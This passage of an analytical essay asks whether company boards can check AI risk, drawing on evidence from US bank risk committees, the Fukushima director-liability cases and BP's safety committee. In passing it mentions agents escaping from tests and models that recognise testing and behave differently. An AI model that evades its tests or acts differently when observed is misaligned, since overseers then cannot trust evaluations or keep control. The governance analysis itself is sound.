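A board should find it easier to sustain a veto on one release than a dismissal, because employees only have to wait and they keep their leader. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's managers accepted two requests for delay supports this, although a long delay to a company's best model would be a harder test. Anthropic's directors could stop a model, but the company would still have to make the payments due under its contracts. At the end of September 2026, it owed $69.8 billion within a year, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term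 investments.

After Altman's return, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. That is now truer in one sense, because if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could try to dissolve the trust by a vote instead of relying on a walkout to get him back.

### Whether governments must decide instead

In December 2023, Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, summarised the broader lesson Tallarita drew from OpenAI's crisis. He argued that a company serious about a social purpose has to restrain its executives as well as its investors, which ordinary corporate governance does not do. Companies can try unusual structures, but the profit motive tends to weaken them, and nobody has yet designed one that withstands it. Making directors independent doesn't solve the problem, because removing a reason to do the wrong thing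 doesn't give them a reason to do the right one. And if an AI system became uncontrollable, even a board devoted to safety might act too late. Tallarita concluded that corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

Toner and McCauley reached a similar view from experience. In a 2024 article for *The Economist*, they wrote that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and called on governments to regulate.

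The argument is strongest on legitimacy, because the people who would bear most of the harm did not elect Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors and cannot remove them. It is also strong on durability, because a company can rewrite its own structure, as Anthropic did between drafts of its prospectus. Even OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. Fried told Fortune that it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask them to modify it if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

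The best reply is that governments need someone inside the company. California began demanding answers about OpenAI's tests after the break-in, and says it still lacks a full list of incidents. A committee of directors can ask for that list without a subpoena, and can stop a test that no regulator knows is running. The main federal bills have not passed, so for now a board's refusal may be the only formal check on some decisions. Tallarita partly agrees, since he thinks good governance can help during the transition.

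The reply justifies giving boards the power to stop a dangerous decision, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone. Directors who say no can still lose their seats, as directors at OpenAI did. If the law also required a regulator's approval to release a model, replacing the directors would not be enough to get it released. If the company had to tell the regulator whenever it removed a member of its safety committee or dissolved a body like Anthropic's trust, officials would know when to look more closely.

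## Whether board oversight has reduced harm in other industries

Stronger boards will make AI safer only if directors who oversee a risk reduce it. The best evidence comes from banking, because US law forced some banks to create a board risk committee when many similar banks already had one, so the two groups can be compared. The closest legal precedent comes from nuclear power, in a lawsuit against directors of a Japanese utility who did not act in time on a disputed forecast of a disaster.

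### The committee that US banks must have

In response to the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee made up of directors. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, as first issued, required the committee to approve the company's risk management policies, review them periodically and oversee how the company applies them (quoted in Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021, *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*). A 2018 law raised the asset threshold to $50 billion.

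Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, list further conditions. The committee must be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent director as chair, meet at least quarterly and include a risk management expert. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets also need a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

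This is stricter than the EU's code for AI developers, which lets a company assign oversight to another independent body. But like the EU's rule on financial firms' computer systems, it covers policies, not individual decisions, so traders can take a ruinous position without asking any director.

### Banks with strong risk controls

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, an influential early study by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that banks with stronger controls did better in the financial crisis. It scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on how they organised their risk management. The score covered both managers and directors, including how much financial expertise the relevant board committee had. Banks that scored high in 2006 had lower "tail risk" in the crisis, meaning their shares lost less on the worst 5% of trading days. The published version, from 2013, adds that these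 banks also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid bad mortgages, without the officer being the reason it is safe. To partly address this, Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over time and used changes in other banks' controls to predict changes in each bank's own. The second method works only if the other banks' changes affect a bank's risk solely through its own controls, which is doubtful when all the banks face the same economy. The index also covers both managers and directors, so it cannot show how much the boards contributed.

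The evidence on board expertise is less encouraging. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others until the crisis began and much worse during it. In a 2012 version, Minton and colleagues found that the result was not explained by powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve anything. The directors seem to have supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

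This correlation may not be causal either, since a bank with complicated investments has more reason to recruit financial experts. Still, it is a warning for AI companies that hope to solve the problem by appointing directors who understand the technology, because experts can judge a danger better but may also be more comfortable accepting it.

### What happened when the law required a committee

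The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a better test of cause and effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues identified 52 banks that had more than $10 billion in assets both when the law passed and in 2014, when the Federal Reserve measured their size. When the law passed, 38 of them already had a risk committee and the other 14 had to create one. If risk committees make banks safer, risk should have fallen more at those 14 banks than at the other 38.

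Share prices became steadier at the banks with new committees, but slightly more so at the 38 banks that already had committees. After adjusting for other differences between the banks, the researchers found that the new committees had no effect. They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold, with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion, and again found no effect.

Only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer. Their risk rose relative to the other banks' by about 23% of the typical level, but four banks are too few to support a general conclusion.

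The comparison could hide a benefit from committees at the 14 banks that did not already have them, because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that did, and so had further to fall afterwards. The researchers therefore repeated the test without 2008 and 2009, and the main result held. Results for a different measure, the chance that a bank would default within a year, were significant in some versions of the test but not in others.

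The study provides little evidence about boards that want a committee. A board that creates one only because the law requires it may give it no real power. Stulz and colleagues looked at banks that had a choice. In 2006, 34 of the 95 banks above the $10 billion threshold had a risk committee. Those 34 were no safer in the crisis than the other 61 and performed no better, and their share prices were somewhat more volatile. The researchers also followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and found that risk did not fall after a bank added a committee, whether voluntarily or because the law required it.

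### Why better information can lead to more risk

Stulz and colleagues argue that we should expect this from a committee that works well, because its main job is to make sure the board can trust the bank's risk figures. Suppose a bank estimates that its trading could lose $100 million on a very bad day. Without a committee, the directors think the true figure could be anywhere from $75 million to $125 million. A committee checks the method and narrows the range to between $90 million and $110 million. The directors now worry less about an unexpectedly large loss, so they may let the traders take more risk.

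The same could happen at an AI company. Directors who doubt the safety team's tests might hold back a model because they cannot tell how dangerous it is, then release it if a new committee improves the tests. That could be a sensible decision, but it shows that a better-informed board will not necessarily be more cautious.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 20 risk committees, for an average of more than two hours each. Only one had been a chief risk officer. The committees spent much of their time on regulatory business, and bank supervisors influenced what the committees discussed. The committees therefore seem to give regulators a way to influence boards, which might be useful even if share prices do not reflect it.

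How a bank oversees risk may matter more than whether it has a risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. *Risk governance*, a later study of US banks, links better performance and lower tail risk to boards that formally set how much risk the bank may take. These findings are also correlations, but they suggest that an AI company's directors should worry less about what a committee is called than about who reports to it and whether it sets limits.

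All these studies measure harm to the bank or its shareholders, not to the people who lost their jobs or homes in the crisis. A committee that protected outsiders at the shareholders' expense could therefore look like a failure.

### The warning at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). The flood cut off the power that cooled the reactors, and three of them melted down. TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster* reports that the meltdown itself killed nobody, but more than 40 hospital patients died after the evacuation.

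Tepco's managers had received a warning. In 2002 a government research body concluded that a large, tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along a deep-sea trench that runs past Fukushima. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any one stretch of it. The evidence was thin, since historians knew of only three such earthquakes in 400 years, none of them off Fukushima. The research body rated the reliability of its own estimates of location and probability C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

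The Tokyo High Court's judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, describes what Tepco did with this forecast. In 2008 a calculation based on it estimated a wave of 15.7 metres. Four of the reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the plant's reference level, so the water around them could be 5.7 metres deep. On 10 June that year, engineers presented the figure to the deputy head of the nuclear division, who had just become a managing director, and asked for approval for defences, which might include a wall 10 metres high.

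The figure startled everyone in the room. But the engineers also told the executive that the 2002 forecast gave no clear grounds for its conclusion. They wanted to use the forecast mainly because scientists could not rule it out and because experts who would review the plant's safety supported it. That summer, the executive decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the question first, which put the defences on hold.

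Tepco's other leaders heard less about the tsunami risk. At a meeting of senior executives in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked why they thought so.

### The ¥13 trillion award and its reversal

Shareholders sued five former Tepco executives on the company's behalf. All five had been directors, but Hamabe notes in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the shareholders did not sue the outside directors. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that all five had neglected their duty and ordered four of them to pay Tepco ¥13.321 trillion, or about $97 billion according to Fortune (2022). The fifth did not have to pay because that director's failure began only in about July 2010, when it may have been too late to prevent the accident.

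The sum, which no individual could pay, consisted of ¥7.08 trillion in compensation to victims, ¥4.62 trillion for decontaminating land and ¥1.62 trillion for dismantling the reactors and dealing with contaminated water.

The District Court considered the 2002 forecast credible and held the directors to a higher standard because a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation" (Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). According to Yamaguchi (*Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022), the court thought the executives could have prevented the disaster by taking the available science more seriously.

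On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It agreed with the shareholders that the directors did not need to foresee a wave as large as the one that came. Any wave that rose above the 10-metre ground would have been enough. But the court then asked what directors who foresaw such a wave would have had to do, and reasoned as follows:

1. If a wave could come at any time, building defences while the reactors ran would mean accepting the risk of a meltdown until the work was complete.
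2. The directors would therefore have had to shut the plant down.
3. A shutdown would have been extremely disruptive, so the forecast had to be reliable enough to justify one, even to people who cared most about the supply of electricity.
4. The forecast was not that reliable, so the directors had no legal duty to act on it.

The court had good grounds for calling a shutdown disruptive. The same calculation showed water reaching a second Tepco plant nearby, and the two plants together generated about 23% of the electricity used in Tepco's region. Fuel for replacement power stations cost more than ten times as much per unit of electricity. On the forecast's reliability, the court cited the C grades and a 2004 survey in which six seismologists gave the forecast's view an average weight of 60%. The government's disaster council had not planned for such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the nuclear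 regulator had not told Tepco to plan for one. None of the engineers or outside experts thought the danger was imminent. The court therefore found it reasonable for the executive to seek a second opinion.

The shareholders also argued that Tepco's directors had failed to set up a proper system for managing risk. The court rejected this partly because the shareholders had not specified what system they meant, and partly because the accident had not been foreseeable enough for any system to matter. The claim would probably have been harder to win in Delaware, where the shareholders would have needed to prove bad faith and not just carelessness. Bad faith would be hard to show because an executive who asks experts to check a warning does not seem to be consciously ignoring it.

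### How credible a forecast must be

The second step of the High Court's argument is the most doubtful, because the court treated a shutdown as the only alternative to doing nothing. The shareholders argued that Tepco could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The court replied that engineers at the time tried to keep water off a site altogether and would not have relied on sealed buildings against a wave that high.

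The owner of another nuclear plant, Tokai No. 2, did take partial measures. It built an embankment and fitted flood doors, finishing in September 2009. The court found that the doors were not properly watertight, and that the company's reason for acting was not that it expected a wave above its site at any moment. Even so, the work shows that a company can take precautions without being sure of a forecast. When people at Tokai's owner discussed Tepco's plan to wait for more research, someone asked whether it was all right to put things off like this.

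How strong the evidence must be before directors act depends on the cost of the precaution. In the simplest model, a precaution is worth taking if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster in a given year, *H* is the harm and *C* is the yearly cost of the precaution. The table shows how far apart the estimates were, using the District Court's ¥13.3 trillion as *H*.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
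|---|---|---|
| Tepco's 2004 study of waves reaching 10 metres | Just under 1 in 100,000 | About ¥130 million |
| Its second study, which arrived weeks after the disaster | Just under 1 in 10,000 | About ¥1.3 billion |
| The 2002 forecast, if every such earthquake off Fukushima caused a meltdown | About 1 in 500 | About ¥27 billion |

The last row is an upper limit, since many such earthquakes would not have sent a 10-metre wave to the plant. Directors who believed the forecast could still have justified spending up to 200 times as much as those who believed the 2004 study. The calculation also counts only Tepco's own losses. A weak forecast might therefore justify flood doors but not a shutdown, and the High Court's all-or-nothing approach does not allow for that answer.

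Hamabe, a law professor, prefers the District Court's ruling and thinks directors may conclude from the reversal that they will never be held responsible for failing to take precautions. The High Court seems to have had a similar worry. It added that courts should now require less specific foresight and place a heavier responsibility on the directors of nuclear companies, because the consequences of an accident are now widely known.

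The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court of Japan, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, published in March, still gave the High Court's decision as the outcome. The shareholders have reason to be pessimistic. *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear Japanese group CNIC, reports that the Supreme Court cleared two of the executives of criminal charges in March 2025. Hamabe notes that the justices in that case did not think the 2002 forecast would have made people see a giant tsunami as a realistic possibility. The shareholders' civil claim requires less proof, but it relies on the same forecast.

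Shareholders who sue before an accident have not done better. In March 2026 a court in Toyama refused to stop Hokuriku Electric from restarting two reactors at its Shika plant. According to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*, the judge said directors would not normally breach their duty if they decided on a restart after experts had examined its safety.

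### Who decided to wait

The High Court noted that shutting down Fukushima would have needed a board resolution, because it was an important matter for the company. One executive postponed the defences without needing a resolution, and the question does not appear to have gone to the full board. Tepco's rules therefore made it harder to shut the plant as a precaution than to keep it running.

AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A schedule might require the directors to approve withdrawing a profitable model, because that is a major business decision, but let a manager ignore the test result that suggested withdrawing it. The imaginary company Larkmoor avoids this by letting managers stop a model and requiring directors to approve the restart. It would also help to count waiting for more research on a possible catastrophe as a decision that managers must report to the board, with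 a date for reconsidering it.

### BP's safety committee

BP, the British oil company, had a board committee for safety before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP's directors had relied on what managers told them about safety at the US refineries, and had not ensured that managers ran an effective system for preventing such accidents. The board then appointed an outside expert to report to it on the refineries. By 2010 it also had a committee of outside directors responsible for safety, ethics and the environment.

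On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout blamed it mainly on poor management by BP and two of its contractors. Shortly before the blowout, people on the rig had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not secure. A committee in London could not have corrected that mistake in time, and the outside expert's job covered refineries, not drilling.

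Boeing also had an accident after improving safety reporting to its board, when a door plug blew out of one of its planes. BP's committee may still have prevented some accidents, though nobody can count them. But BP's board had directed its most independent source of information at the place where the last disaster happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, an AI company's directors might likewise learn a lot about agents that escape from tests and very little about other risks, such as the theft of its model weights.

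### What carries over to AI

The bank studies could compare dozens of companies over more than a decade, using daily share prices. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and none of their models has yet caused mass casualties. Even if board committees halved the risk of an AI catastrophe, a similar study could not detect the benefit for many years, so the lack of evidence for AI safety committees does not count against them.

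The finding that committees do not make banks safer may apply to some AI companies more than others. Bank directors generally try to serve shareholders, so they understandably use better information to take profitable risks. Microsoft's directors are in much the same position. But members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, so the bank studies are a poor guide to what they will do. The studies would be a better guide if committee members came to think like the company's other directors, which is a real danger because most committee members also sit on the company's board.

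Regulation also makes it harder to compare banks with AI companies. A bank's risk committee works alongside government examiners, who can punish the bank for ignoring the committee. Most AI companies' committees have no such support, so they may achieve even less. On the other hand, the Dodd-Frank Act introduced many other rules at the same time as the committees, and those rules may have left the committees little to add. A committee could make more difference in an industry with fewer rules.

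Fukushima is closer to the problem AI directors face, because the 2002 forecast also concerned something that had never happened at that location. Kierans and colleagues, who use nuclear power as a model for AI liability, concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem less clear than those of nuclear accidents. Directors could use this to argue that a warning was too speculative. Unlike an earthquake, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

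AI directors would have a weaker excuse than Tepco's in two other respects. The forecast that Tepco doubted came from outside, but an AI company usually writes its own capability thresholds and runs its own tests. Its directors would find it awkward to call a result unreliable when the company had promised the public to act on it. The precaution would also be much less disruptive. Delaying a new model by a month would lose the company money and perhaps customers, whereas Tepco's precaution would have deprived a region of nearly a quarter of its electricity. The High Court's reasoning implies that a more burdensome precaution requires a more credible forecast. If so, a fairly weak warning should be enough to justify delaying a model.

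That changes once many people rely on a model, because directors could then argue against withdrawing it, much as Tepco's directors argued against a shutdown. Their best chance to act on weak evidence is therefore before release, when a delay causes little disruption.
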